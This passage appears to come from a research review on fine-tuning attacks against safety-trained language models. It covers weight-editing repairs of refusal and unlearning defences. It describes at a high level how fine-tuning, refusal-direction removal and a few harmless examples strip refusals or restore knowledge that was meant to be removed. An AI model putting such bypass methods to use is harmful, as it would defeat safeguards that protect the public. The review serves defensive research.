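$$\varepsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla h(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla h(\theta)\rVert}.$$

The size limit $\rho$ plays the same role as $\lambda$ in RESTA. The method computes $\varepsilon$ while training on the new task and applies it to the model at the end. In Llama-2-7B, this last step cut harmful answers from 44.3% to 20.1% with no loss in mathematics performance. The perturbation was largest in the early layers of Llama-2 but in the final layers of Qwen2-7B. This pattern shows where small changes most affect the loss on harmful answers. Wang and colleagues take it to show where each model keeps its safety, but that doesn't follow, because the attack may have acted elsewhere.

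Safe LoRA had almost no effect when tested on three chat models with the same kind of mixed data. Llama-2's rate of harmful answers fell from 47.2% to 46.8%, and the rate rose slightly in the other two models. The settings may explain this, since Safe LoRA's results depend on the threshold and the number of layers it filters, but the result suggests that the method needs careful tuning.

### Writing refusal back into the weights

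Two methods start from the refusal direction. Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI), which Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Turning the Spell Around*, edits every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat{s}\,\bar{w}^\top.$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1 and $\bar{w}$ is the average row of $W$. For an input $x$, the edit adds $\alpha(\bar{w}^\top x)\hat{s}$ to the output of $W$. The formula includes no test for whether the prompt is harmful or the model has lost any safety.

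ROSI increases refusals even in undamaged models. The edit raised the share of harmful requests refused from 81.3% to 99.5% in Yi-6B-Chat and from 79.5% to 92.7% in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. No attack had removed anything from these models for the edit to restore, which is the clearest reason not to infer what an attack damaged from the edit that repairs it.

Abu Shairah and colleagues also edited four Dolphin models, which their developers had trained to ignore safety. The edit raised refusals from 65.8% to 100% in the version based on Llama-3.1-8B. To find a good refusal direction, the team first gave each model a system prompt telling it to reject harmful requests, then removed the prompt for testing. Without that step, the edit still helped the Llama-3.1-8B model but made the other three refuse less often. The team concludes that uncensored models retain a latent safety direction. The models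 could still refuse when told to, but the experiment doesn't show whether this ability came from earlier safety training or just from a general ability to follow instructions.

A more selective method, SPECTRA, comes from Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. It takes the refusal direction $r$ from the original aligned model and writes it into a fine-tuned one. First, they run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model and find the main directions in the output of one matrix $W$. With $\Pi$ for the projection onto those directions, the edited matrix is

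$$W' = W + \alpha\, r\, r^\top \Pi\, W.$$

If the old output was $h$, the new one is $h + \alpha\,(r^\top \Pi h)\,r$. The edit therefore amplifies any refusal signal already present and adds nothing if there is none. For example, if fine-tuning has reduced the signal to 0.75 of its original strength, amplifying it by a third restores it.

A successful SPECTRA repair is therefore better evidence than a ROSI repair that some of the original mechanism survives. The evidence covers only damage from harmless fine-tuning, since all five models were trained on medical, legal or financial data. The Gemma-2 finance model answered 21% of direct harmful requests before the edit and none after it. On harmful questions about finance, its rate fell from 71.8% to 7.0%. The Llama-2 finance model's rate on the same questions fell much less, from 8.5% to 7.1%.

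Chhabra and colleagues also found that, in the Llama-2 medical model, the layer they edited wrote about a quarter less along the refusal direction than it had in the original. This loss came mainly from changes in the layer's inputs, so the damage lay in earlier layers. Changes to the layer's own output weights caused almost none of it. The repair therefore worked by boosting the signal in a later layer, without correcting the weights mainly responsible for the loss.

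### How much changes, and at what cost?

The next table gives one result for each method. The tests and judges differ, so the rates are not comparable between rows.

| Method | Model | Earlier training | What the repair changes | Harmful answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESTA | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmless mathematics | Every fine-tuned matrix | 31.1% → 10.5% | 26.4 → 26.4 |
| Safe LoRA | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Summaries and harmful examples | 11% of adapted matrices | 45.5% → 8.8% | 50.7 → 49.8 |
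| SafeMERGE | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmless mathematics | 28 LoRA layers | 27.8% → 7.5% | 27.4 → 27.0 |
| Antidote | Llama-2-7B | Sentiment labels and harmful examples | 10% of weights | 79.4% → 64.6% | 95.2 → 93.4 |
| Panacea | Llama-2-7B | Mathematics and harmful examples | Potentially every trained weight | 44.3% → 20.1% | 16.0 → 16.7 |
| ROSI | Dolphin (Llama-3.1-8B) | Deliberate removal of safety | Every matrix that writes to the residual stream | 34.2% → 0% | 59.0 → 58.9 (general knowledge) |
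| SPECTRA | Gemma-2-9B | Harmless finance data | One matrix | 21% → 0% | 68.0 → 66.7 |

Few of these repairs change only a small number of parameters. ROSI uses just two short lists of numbers per matrix, but it changes almost every entry in the matrix. SPECTRA comes closest, editing two matrices in a single layer of Llama-2, which hold less than 1% of the model's weights.

### False refusals and new attacks

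Task scores can miss a repair's main side effect, false refusals, because a model that refuses harmless questions may still do well in mathematics. Chhabra and colleagues gave their five models 1,000 harmless instructions before and after each repair. SPECTRA changed the rate of false refusals by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points. ROSI raised it by 5.7 to 9.5 points and SafeMERGE by 11.2 to 19.1. The comparison doesn't include how much safety ROSI and SafeMERGE restored in these models, and a method that pushes a model harder toward refusal would cause it to refuse more harmful and harmless requests alike. Abu Shairah and colleagues found smaller effects from ROSI in undamaged models. The largest was in Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose compliance with harmless instructions fell from 98.6% to 91.4%.

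Resistance to jailbreaks also varies. One attack appends an optimised string of characters to the request. SPECTRA cut its success rate from 31% to 6% in the Llama-2 medical model but only from 66% to 43% in the legal one. The Dolphin model that refused every direct request after ROSI still complied with 82.3% of prompts in a standard jailbreak set, down from 90.3%, so its new refusals evidently depended heavily on how the user phrased the request.

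None of these experiments tests whether a repaired model resists a second round of harmful fine-tuning. There is little reason to expect much resistance, because a repair that brings the weights close to those of the aligned model also restores a model that a few harmful examples could break. Orgad and colleagues' results with pruned models support this expectation, since harmful fine-tuning largely restored those models' harmful answers. A direct test would give the original and repaired models the same harmful training and compare how quickly each stops refusing.

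## Do models trained to refuse by different methods break along the same route?

An attack or repair that works on one aligned model may fail on another that learned to refuse in a different way. Most experiments so far can't separate the effects of different kinds of safety training, because they started from finished chat models whose developers had combined several kinds. A direct test would apply the same attack to models with different safety training and check whether they stop refusing by the same route, meaning the same internal change. One route might be a weaker refusal signal in the middle layers, and another a stronger push towards compliance in the late layers.

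No published study appears to have fully tested this. Partial tests suggest that SFT and preference training leave models with much the same weakness, while training a model to reason about safety may not.

### The experiment that would answer the question

The experiment would start from one model with instruction training but no safety training. Researchers would train three copies to refuse the same harmful prompts, one with SFT, one with DPO and one with reinforcement learning. They would then fine-tune every copy on the same harmful examples. They would measure the refusal component before and after this fine-tuning, the change in the weights, and the layer at which patching in the aligned model's state restores refusal.

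The copies would need to match in how strongly they refuse, as well as how often. Suppose two models both refuse 95% of harmful prompts, but the refusal logit is typically 2 above the compliance logit in one model and 5 above it in the other. An attack that narrows both gaps by 3 ends refusal in the first model but not in the second. The amount of safety training also matters. Perin and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B with DPO and then trained it on school mathematics. Attack success afterwards was 33% when the safety training had used 22,500 examples, but 15% when it had used 65,600.

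Comparing the weight changes would need a control, because the same harmful data could push any model in a similar direction. Let $h_{\text{SFT}}$ and $h_{\text{DPO}}$ be the changes that the attack makes to two of the aligned copies, and let $h_0$ and $h_0'$ be the changes it makes in two separate runs on a copy with no safety training. The useful quantity is

$$\cos(h_{\text{SFT}} - h_0,\; h_{\text{DPO}} - h_0').$$

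Subtracting the same control run from both the SFT and DPO results would make them look similar even if they had nothing else in common. The researchers would also need several runs of each method, since a difference between SFT and DPO means little if two SFT runs differ just as much.

Matching models on both compliance and other abilities is difficult in practice. When Kabir and Tiganj compared attacks, stopping harmful SFT early left the model less compliant than RLVR did, but continuing it damaged the model's other abilities. Researchers who vary the safety training would face the same kind of choice during that training, before the attack.

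### One attack on differently trained models

Guo and colleagues ran the attack experiment that comes closest to answering this question. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training by SFT, using 256 examples for one version and about 10,000 for another, and they trained a third Llama-3.1 version with DPO. Attacks on all three initially succeeded 0% of the time. After the models were trained on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, the rates rose to 85.7% and 59.6% for the SFT versions and 67.0% for the DPO version. Because the DPO rate fell between the two SFT rates, the training method seems to matter no more than the amount of safety data.

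This shows similar fragility but doesn't establish that the models break along the same route, because the team reports internal measurements only for an SFT version. In that model, the safety loss became much more sensitive to changes in the last layer's MLP output matrix, and its curvature along the most sensitive direction rose 11.2-fold. The corresponding curvature for science questions, in a model trained to answer them, rose only 1.2-fold. Repeating these measurements on the DPO model would provide much of the missing evidence. The shared weakness might also come from Meta's original safety training, which the SFT versions inherited and the DPO version probably did too.

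Lee, Lee and colleagues attacked several models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Tulu-3-8B, which different organisations post-trained from the same pretrained model. Their transition depths were only about two layers apart, while those of the Qwen and Yi models were proportionally deeper. Perhaps the pretrained model influences where refusal breaks more than the safety training does. However, this is only one pair of models, and both organisations used SFT and DPO.

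*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) compared several defences for Gemma-2-9B under the same harmless and harmful fine-tuning. Harmless fine-tuning quickly undid deep alignment, which trains a model to return to a refusal even after its reply has begun harmfully. A defence that uses the model's latent safety signals held up longer under both kinds of fine-tuning, so some of those signals evidently lasted longer than the refusals. The test used replies that an attacker had already started, which are harder to defend against than ordinary requests.

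### Refusal circuits after three kinds of training

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) give the most detailed comparison of safety training methods. They trained each of three pretrained models in three ways: ordinary SFT; reasoning-augmented SFT, which adds a written explanation of why each request is safe or harmful before the answer; and ORPO, which combines imitation and preference training. They then used activation patching to find which attention heads and MLP blocks had the largest effects on refusal.

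| Model | Safety training | Attack success | False refusals | Parts with the largest effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 34.3% | 59.6% | One late attention head that opposes refusal |
| | Reasoning SFT | 6.7% | 42.8% | The last MLP block |
| | ORPO | 1.2% | 34.4% | Several late MLP blocks |
| Gemma-2-9B | SFT | 31.0% | 36.0% | Many parts with similar effects |
| | Reasoning SFT | 7.9% | 0.8% | Late MLP blocks, some for refusal and some against |
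| | ORPO | 0.0% | 31.6% | Many parts with similar effects |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 7.4% | 62.4% | Late MLP blocks that promote refusal |
| | Reasoning SFT | 4.3% | 24.0% | A late MLP block that opposes refusal |
| | ORPO | 3.8% | 32.0% | Late MLP blocks that promote refusal |

Attack success is the average over direct requests and six styles of jailbreak. False refusals are refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

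The circuits depend on the architecture as well as the training. With the same SFT data, refusal relied on a dominant attention head in Llama, was spread evenly in Gemma, and relied on MLP blocks in Qwen. In all three models, though, the refusal directions from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning SFT. In Gemma's late layers, the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions was still 0.72.

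Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training method shapes refusal, and not just the data. Their results could equally support the opposite emphasis. Ordinary and reasoning SFT use the same loss and differ in the text the model imitates, while ORPO has a different loss. If the loss were what mattered most, ORPO should have been the odd one out. (ORPO also used a different training set, of 11,179 prompts, because it needs pairs of answers.)

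The reasoning models may also look different because they commit to refusing or complying later. The Gemma and Qwen versions begin almost every reply with an explanation, whether or not the prompt is harmful, so they may not have committed to either by the end of the prompt. This can't fully account for the difference, because Llama's reasoning version often refused direct requests without any visible reasoning, and its refusal direction also differed.

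Some of the differences between circuits may be noise. When Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly resampled the prompts for Gemma, the new rankings of parts had an average correlation of only 0.45 with the original ranking after SFT and 0.39 after ORPO, compared with 0.93 after reasoning SFT. The rankings were more stable in Llama and Qwen.

*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger reason for caution. The researchers searched for small sets of MLP neurons that could produce refusals without the other MLP neurons. When they repeated the search on the same version of Llama-3-8B, the average overlap between sets was only 0.26, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set. If the sets are equal in size, two sets share about 41% of their neurons on average. That is far above chance, which would give an overlap below 0.01 for sets of that size. But if two searches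 of one model can return such different circuits, finding different circuits in an SFT model and a DPO model doesn't show that they refuse in different ways.

Nguyen and colleagues also took their circuits from the five layers with the largest patching effects, and the parts they highlight are all near the end of the network. In the attacked Llama that Lee, Lee and colleagues studied, the damage had built up by the middle layers. The circuits Nguyen and colleagues compared may therefore mostly carry out a decision that an attack would disrupt in earlier layers.

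The team tested the nine models with jailbreak prompts and by steering their activations, but not with a fine-tuning attack. The models' refusal rates already differed widely at the start. Steering away from refusal was the closest test to an attack. At the strongest setting, jailbreak success rose from 3.2% to 4.0% in the Gemma ORPO model and from 31.2% to 39.6% in the Qwen SFT model. Because those two models differ in architecture, training and initial safety, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the training method. The study shows that safety training can change how a model computes refusal, but not whether harmful fine-tuning would then break refusal differently.

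### What the model learns to write

If the text of the safe answers matters more than the loss, changing only the text should change what later training does. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues tested this on three pretrained models in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026). They used SFT to teach one version of each model stock refusals and another version answers that explained why the particular request was harmful. They then trained both versions on 10,000 harmless instructions. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

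| Model | Safe answers in training | Before harmless fine-tuning | After | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stock refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% | 25.6 |
| | Explanations | 28.8% | 58.7% | 29.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Stock refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% | 62.6 |
| | Explanations | 10.5% | 70.1% | 59.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Stock refusals | 41.9% | 79.8% | 38.0 |
| | Explanations | 35.1% | 60.6% | 25.5 |

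The models that learned explanations were always safer after harmful fine-tuning, which Zhang and colleagues present as better retention, but they were also safer before it. Explanations reduced the loss of safety clearly in Llama, slightly in Mistral and not at all in Qwen.

The team ran a similar comparison with DPO, where changing the preferred answers made only a small difference. Two Mistral models started with similarly low rates of harmful answers, 0.06% and 0.19% of requests. After the same harmless fine-tuning, the rates were 75.4% for the ordinary version and 71.3% for the version trained to prefer safe answers that were also helpful.

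Zhang and colleagues also compared the gradients of the two kinds of answer, using the matrix that converts hidden vectors to token scores. Their cosine similarity was −0.05, so the two answers pushed that matrix in nearly perpendicular directions. This might seem to show that they install safety in different ways, but much of it could be due to vocabulary. For a hidden vector $h$, predicted probabilities $p$ and a target token with one-hot vector $e_y$, the gradient on this matrix is

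$$(p - e_y)\,h^\top.$$

Training on answers that use different words raises the scores of different tokens and so changes different rows of the matrix, even if the model reaches both answers through the same internal signal. Comparing gradients in the middle layers would be more informative.

### Equal refusal rates can hide a difference

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) kept the safety training fixed and varied the training just before it. They took an early version of OLMo-2-1B, trained on 49 billion tokens, and trained copies of it on another 500 million tokens from different sources. One copy was trained on ordinary web text and another on safety text, consisting of harmful scenarios with unsafe drafts and critiques of them. All the copies then received identical SFT, which included refusals, followed by identical DPO on general preference data.

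After SFT, the web copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety copy 88.2%. DPO then lowered the web copy's refusal rate by 32.2 points and the safety copy's by 24.0. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task also lowered the web copy's rate more, by 16.9 points compared with 6.1, although both copies learned the arithmetic equally well.

The order of the text mattered in another experiment, which trained two copies on the same safety text and the same filtered web text in opposite orders. On one set of harmful prompts, the copy trained on the safety text last lost 2.6 points of refusal during DPO, compared with 12.7 for the copy trained on it first. The benefit also shrank as the 500 million tokens became a smaller share of pretraining, from 9.1 points in the early model to about 0.5 in one already trained on 4 trillion tokens. The effect may therefore be negligible in a fully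 trained model unless many more tokens are used. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, so the text had strengthened refusal in general.

The obvious internal measurements did not explain why the safety copy kept more of its refusals than the other copy. In a check on a single run, DPO changed the weights of both copies by the same relative amount, about 0.17%. Hidden vectors for harmful prompts drifted slightly further in the safety copy, even though it lost fewer refusals. Projections onto the refusal direction didn't clearly separate the two. Lu and colleagues conclude only that the safety copy's refusals survived for some reason other than DPO barely changing it.

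Two updates of equal length can still point in different directions, and equal lengths are unsurprising when both copies train on the same data with the same settings. The safety copy might also have started with a larger refusal margin, as in the example of the two logit gaps. DPO could then have weakened refusal by the same route in both copies, but with a larger margin to overcome in the safety copy. Since the later training was ordinary DPO or arithmetic, the study doesn't show whether the safety copy's advantage would survive training on harmful examples.

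### One route or several?

The case for a single route is strongest for SFT and preference training. In Jain and colleagues' toy language, SFT, DPO and unlearning all produced similar safety updates, and Arditi and colleagues found a controlling refusal direction in chat models of both kinds. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical reason to expect this. For a harmful prompt $x$ with a refusal $r$ and a harmful answer $a$, the gradient of DPO at the start of training is

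$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log p(r \mid x) - \nabla \log p(a \mid x)\right],$$

where $\beta$ is a constant that scales the preference. The first term is the SFT gradient multiplied by $\beta/2$. So DPO begins by doing what SFT does, while also making the harmful answer less likely.

The paper then proves that later tokens contribute little to either gradient if the starting model already continues a reply consistently with its opening. Both methods would therefore work mainly by changing the opening, and an attack could undo either by changing it back. But the proof covers DPO only at the start of training, and two models can produce the same opening words using different layers.

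Yu and colleagues provide some experimental evidence that SFT and DPO can build safety in the same small set of weights. They found a refusal circuit in each of three pretrained models, then allowed safety training to change only the weights in that circuit. Compared with unrestricted training, this lowered average attack success by 2.3 points with SFT and 6.5 points with DPO. However, unrestricted training may not build safety in those weights.

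The same study also gives a reason to expect several routes, even within one model. If several partly separate circuits can each produce refusals, an attack might disable different ones on different runs. It is less clear how many of these circuits a model normally uses. In one test, the circuits from pretrained models refused every harmful request, although the full models refused only 16 to 48%. The search for circuits selected neurons for their ability to produce refusals, so it may have partly assembled a refusing network that the full model doesn't use.

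The evidence for a separate route is strongest for reasoning-based safety training, where the refusal direction differed in all three of Nguyen and colleagues' models. In Yong and Bach's reasoning models, the reasoning identified requests as harmful but then included made-up excuses for answering them. Harmful fine-tuning could therefore make a model unsafe by changing the reasoning it uses to decide whether to refuse, a step that models trained on short refusals lack. Fine-tuning both kinds of model on the same harmful examples, with and without written reasoning, would test this.

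## What does fine-tuning undo after unlearning or adversarial training?

A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge it withholds. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge, so that an attacker would have to teach it to the model again, and several related methods are meant to make safeguards hard to train out. In most tests, though, brief fine-tuning restores much of what the model had apparently lost, sometimes even when the fine-tuning data contain none of it.

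### What the methods change

The simplest gradient-based method, gradient difference, minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

The first term makes the unwanted text less probable, the second keeps other text probable, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a variant of DPO that uses only answers to avoid. Both methods compute their loss from the model's outputs, so training can succeed by blocking the path from a stored fact to the answer without removing the fact.

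Other methods work on the hidden vectors. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disturbs these vectors in a few layers when the prompt concerns a dangerous subject and preserves them otherwise. RepNoise pushes the hidden vectors for harmful text towards random noise. Circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, trains low-rank additions to the weights until the hidden vectors for harmful text are perpendicular to the original ones.

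Vectors perpendicular to the originals can still carry the same information. Suppose two facts originally produce the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$, and circuit breaking moves them to $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$. A later layer that reads the first coordinate now gets zero for both, but the second coordinate still differs between the two facts. The new weights are also just the original weights plus an addition, so subtracting the addition would restore the old model exactly. An attacker who doesn't know what was added may be able to approximate that subtraction by fine-tuning.

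Latent adversarial training (LAT) prepares the model for an attack by disturbing its hidden vectors, while TAR does so by simulating fine-tuning. Developers can combine LAT with unlearning or circuit breaking.

### How much comes back

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight such methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of specialist biology used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Guessing scores 0.25. They then attacked each model through its prompts, activations and weights. The table covers six of the methods. The share regained is the rise in accuracy divided by the accuracy originally lost, and the last column gives a score from 0 to 1 for open-ended conversation.

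| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Share of the loss regained | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | – | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 93% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 70% | 0.68 |
| RMU with LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 84% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 88% | 0.71 |
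| Circuit breaking | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 91% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 19% | 0.12 |

Fine-tuning attacks were especially effective, though none lasted more than 16 steps. A single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. Before the attacks, circuit breaking had the best balance of forgetting and general ability, and it resisted prompt attacks very well, but neither result predicted how well it would resist fine-tuning.

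Some of the fine-tuning data came from the same collection of biology papers that the models had unlearned. A little of the rise could therefore come from new learning, although 16 steps is very little training to learn a specialist subject.

### Why unseen facts show that knowledge was hidden

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that rules out new learning. Suppose a model has unlearned the years of 100 unrelated events. An attacker trains it on the correct years for 80 of them, then asks about the other 20. Because the events are unrelated, the 80 years don't help the model work out the rest. If it now gets the other 20 right, those years must have stayed in its weights, and the training only made the model use them again.

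Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, $\theta$ the original weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Deeb and Roger count the answer as removed only if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

meaning that the unlearned weights carry no information about it. Training on unrelated facts cannot create that information. Accuracy above chance on the unseen questions therefore shows that the quantity was not zero.

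The experiments tested Llama 3 8B on dates of twentieth-century events, general knowledge and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. After unlearning by gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers, the model was retrained on 628 questions from each dataset and tested on 157 others. When unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%, retraining raised accuracy on the unseen questions to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining.

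The 88% figure includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 70% on four-way questions, 88% of that is about 62%, but guessing alone would score 25%, or about 36% of the original score. Counting only accuracy above chance, the recovery in this example is still about 81%. Stronger unlearning didn't help much either. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep had fallen to 25%, and retraining still recovered most of the event dates.

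They also checked the test on a model where they knew which layers held the facts. They taught it random birthdays while freezing the upper half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the upper half. The lower half still held the facts, so the unlearning could only override them. Unlearning cut accuracy on those birthdays from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same kind of retraining.

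A failure to recover facts is weaker evidence than a success, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, where retraining on other facts wouldn't reach it. This caveat applies to a test on birthdays learned by fine-tuning the whole model. Recovery was below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers, while guessing alone would give at least 25%, but RMU still hid the birthdays without removing them. Recently learned facts may be easier to erase than facts from pretraining, so tests that use invented facts can make unlearning look more durable than it is.

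### Ten examples that contain none of the answers

Unlearning can be even easier to undo than refusal training. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with ordinary DPO, which they used to train Zephyr-7B to refuse questions on the same dangerous subjects. They fine-tuned each model on ten texts about subjects it was meant to retain, such as general biology. In a separate test, they removed particular directions from the activations without changing the weights, much as Arditi and colleagues had done with refusal. The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where the original model scored 64.4%.

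| Safeguard | Before any attack | After ten harmless texts | After removing directions | General knowledge (originally 58.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 64.7% | 57.1% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 45.1% | 52.1% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.0% | 50.7% | 49.7% |

Removing directions changes no weights, so the RMU model must have kept essentially all its knowledge. RMU seems to work by detecting a dangerous subject and then adding noise that persists in the residual stream, so an attack only has to keep the noise from being triggered. NPO held up better, but it also did more damage to general knowledge.

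RMU changes the model at an earlier point than refusal training does. Using the logit lens, Łucki and colleagues could still read the right answer about half the time from the best intermediate layer of the DPO model, but did little better than chance at any layer of the RMU model. Yet fine-tuning on ten harmless texts undid more of RMU's effect than of DPO's, so failing to find knowledge with the logit lens or a probe is poor evidence that it is gone.

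RMU changes where the safeguard acts, but the failure is still a kind of override, because the model retains usable knowledge and fine-tuning can disable the safeguard that blocks it. Łucki and colleagues didn't apply the logit lens to the fine-tuned models, so we don't know whether fine-tuning removes the noise or stops it from affecting later layers.

### Does sentence structure matter more than subject?

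Harmless data can also bring back specific facts. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that data on a related subject had little advantage over other data when they gave every dataset the same number of training steps and recorded the highest recovery. In a test on Harry Potter, meaningless filler text worked about as well as passages about Harry Potter. Earlier work had suggested that related data works best, but the closely related datasets in an earlier benchmark were larger, so one pass through them involved more training. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when researchers stopped.

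They then compared subject and sentence structure directly. They started with a Llama-2 model that had learned facts about 200 fictional authors and made it unlearn ten of them. The target questions asked for an author's full name, given a birthplace and date of birth. One set of harmless training data asked other things about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form of words as the target questions. To measure similarity, the team counted the single-character edits $d$ needed to turn one text into another:

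$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}.$$

The average was 0.45 for the similarly worded set and 0.23 for the set on the same authors.

Training on the similarly worded questions restored more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods the team tried. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent (gradient difference without the second term), training on questions about the same authors restored nothing, however long it lasted, even though those questions contained the forgotten names. Training on questions about other authors restored names after a few steps. Those questions didn't contain the forgotten names, so they can't have taught them to the model, and the names must still have been in the weights.

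Yoon and colleagues conclude that similar syntax drives relearning, because it changes the weights in much the same direction as training on the forgotten text would. But both kinds of name question also ask the model to go from a birthplace and date to a name, so the training may have restored that operation rather than a sentence pattern. Asking for names in very different words would help distinguish these explanations. The team also found that paraphrasing the unwanted text in many ways before unlearning it made forgetting faster and relearning weaker, which gives some support for the role of wording.

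Retraining on some unlearned facts doesn't always restore others with a similar structure. Deeb and Roger's birthday questions all had the same form, but after unlearning with gradient difference, retraining on some of them barely restored the others. Both experiments used invented facts learned in fine-tuning, so the finding about structure is less certain for knowledge from pretraining, and neither tested whether it applies to refusal.

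### Circuit breakers, latent training and noise

Circuit breakers have produced the most contradictory results. In Asif and Amiri's ten-example test, they held attack success to between 0.22 and 0.30 across Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, compared with about 0.7 after ordinary fine-tuning. But Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that circuit breakers left Llama-3-8B-Instruct more vulnerable to jailbreaks after fine-tuning attacks. Averaged over five such attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 84.8% of the time with circuit breakers and 72.5% without them.

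The two results may answer different questions. Asif and Amiri list circuit breakers among methods for adapting an aligned model, and don't make clear whether the circuit-breaking training came before the harmful examples or ran alongside them. A company that fine-tunes a model for its customers can run a protective method during training, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out. Tamirisa and colleagues tested the situation where the weights have been downloaded, as did Che and colleagues, who got similarly poor results.

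LAT adds little protection against fine-tuning. In Che and colleagues' comparison, RMU with LAT had higher accuracy on the dangerous material after the attack than RMU alone, although the two models also differed beforehand. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that circuit breakers worked about as well with LAT as without it, except that LAT tended to help against some prompt attacks. This makes sense because LAT prepares a model for disturbances to its activations while the weights stay fixed, and fine-tuning changes the weights.

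RepNoise was a more direct attempt to resist fine-tuning, but fine-tuning has still overcome its protection. When Deeb and Roger tried a wider range of ways to retrain a RepNoise model, they recovered as much accuracy on unseen questions as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Che and colleagues restored 88% of what RepNoise had suppressed. Tamirisa and colleagues measured an average attack success of 74.5% against it, about the same as for ordinary refusal training, though their RepNoise model was an older Llama. RepNoise may slow some attacks, but an attacker who tries several can still recover the knowledge.

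### Training against simulated attacks

TAR comes closest to training a model for the attack it will face. The developer simulates a short fine-tuning attack on a copy of the model, measures how far the copy has become unsafe, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack gets less far. Tamirisa and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

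where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the copy is still safe after the attack, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ protects ordinary abilities. Tracing how the original weights affect the end of a whole training run would be very expensive. They instead compute the gradient on the attacked copy and apply it to the original.

Maximising the attacker's loss, an objective from earlier work, only delays the attack. When Tamirisa and colleagues used it as $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of each simulated attack but soon fell again. Training the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about every next word worked better, and eventually kept the loss high throughout the simulated attack.

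The final model resisted fine-tuning well in the team's own tests. Its accuracy on the biology questions averaged 35.2% across 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, compared with 64.9% for RMU and 70.5% for an unprotected model. But its accuracy on other subjects fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. The gain was smaller for refusals, where attacks succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% after ordinary refusal training.

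An average can also overstate security, because an attacker needs only one method that works. If 22 of the 26 attacks had left accuracy at its starting value of 28.1% and the other four had restored the full 70.5%, the average would have been 34.6%, almost exactly the reported figure. The team does say that TAR was less reliable against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from the simulated ones.

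In Che and colleagues' tests, only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised the TAR model's accuracy by more than ten points. But they consider this robustness unremarkable because the model often struggled to write fluently and its conversation score was 0.12, compared with 0.78 for the original Llama. TAR does seem to make fine-tuning attacks harder, but part of the effect may come from general damage that makes the model harder to train for any purpose. Fine-tuning it on a harmless new subject and measuring how fast it learns would help settle this.

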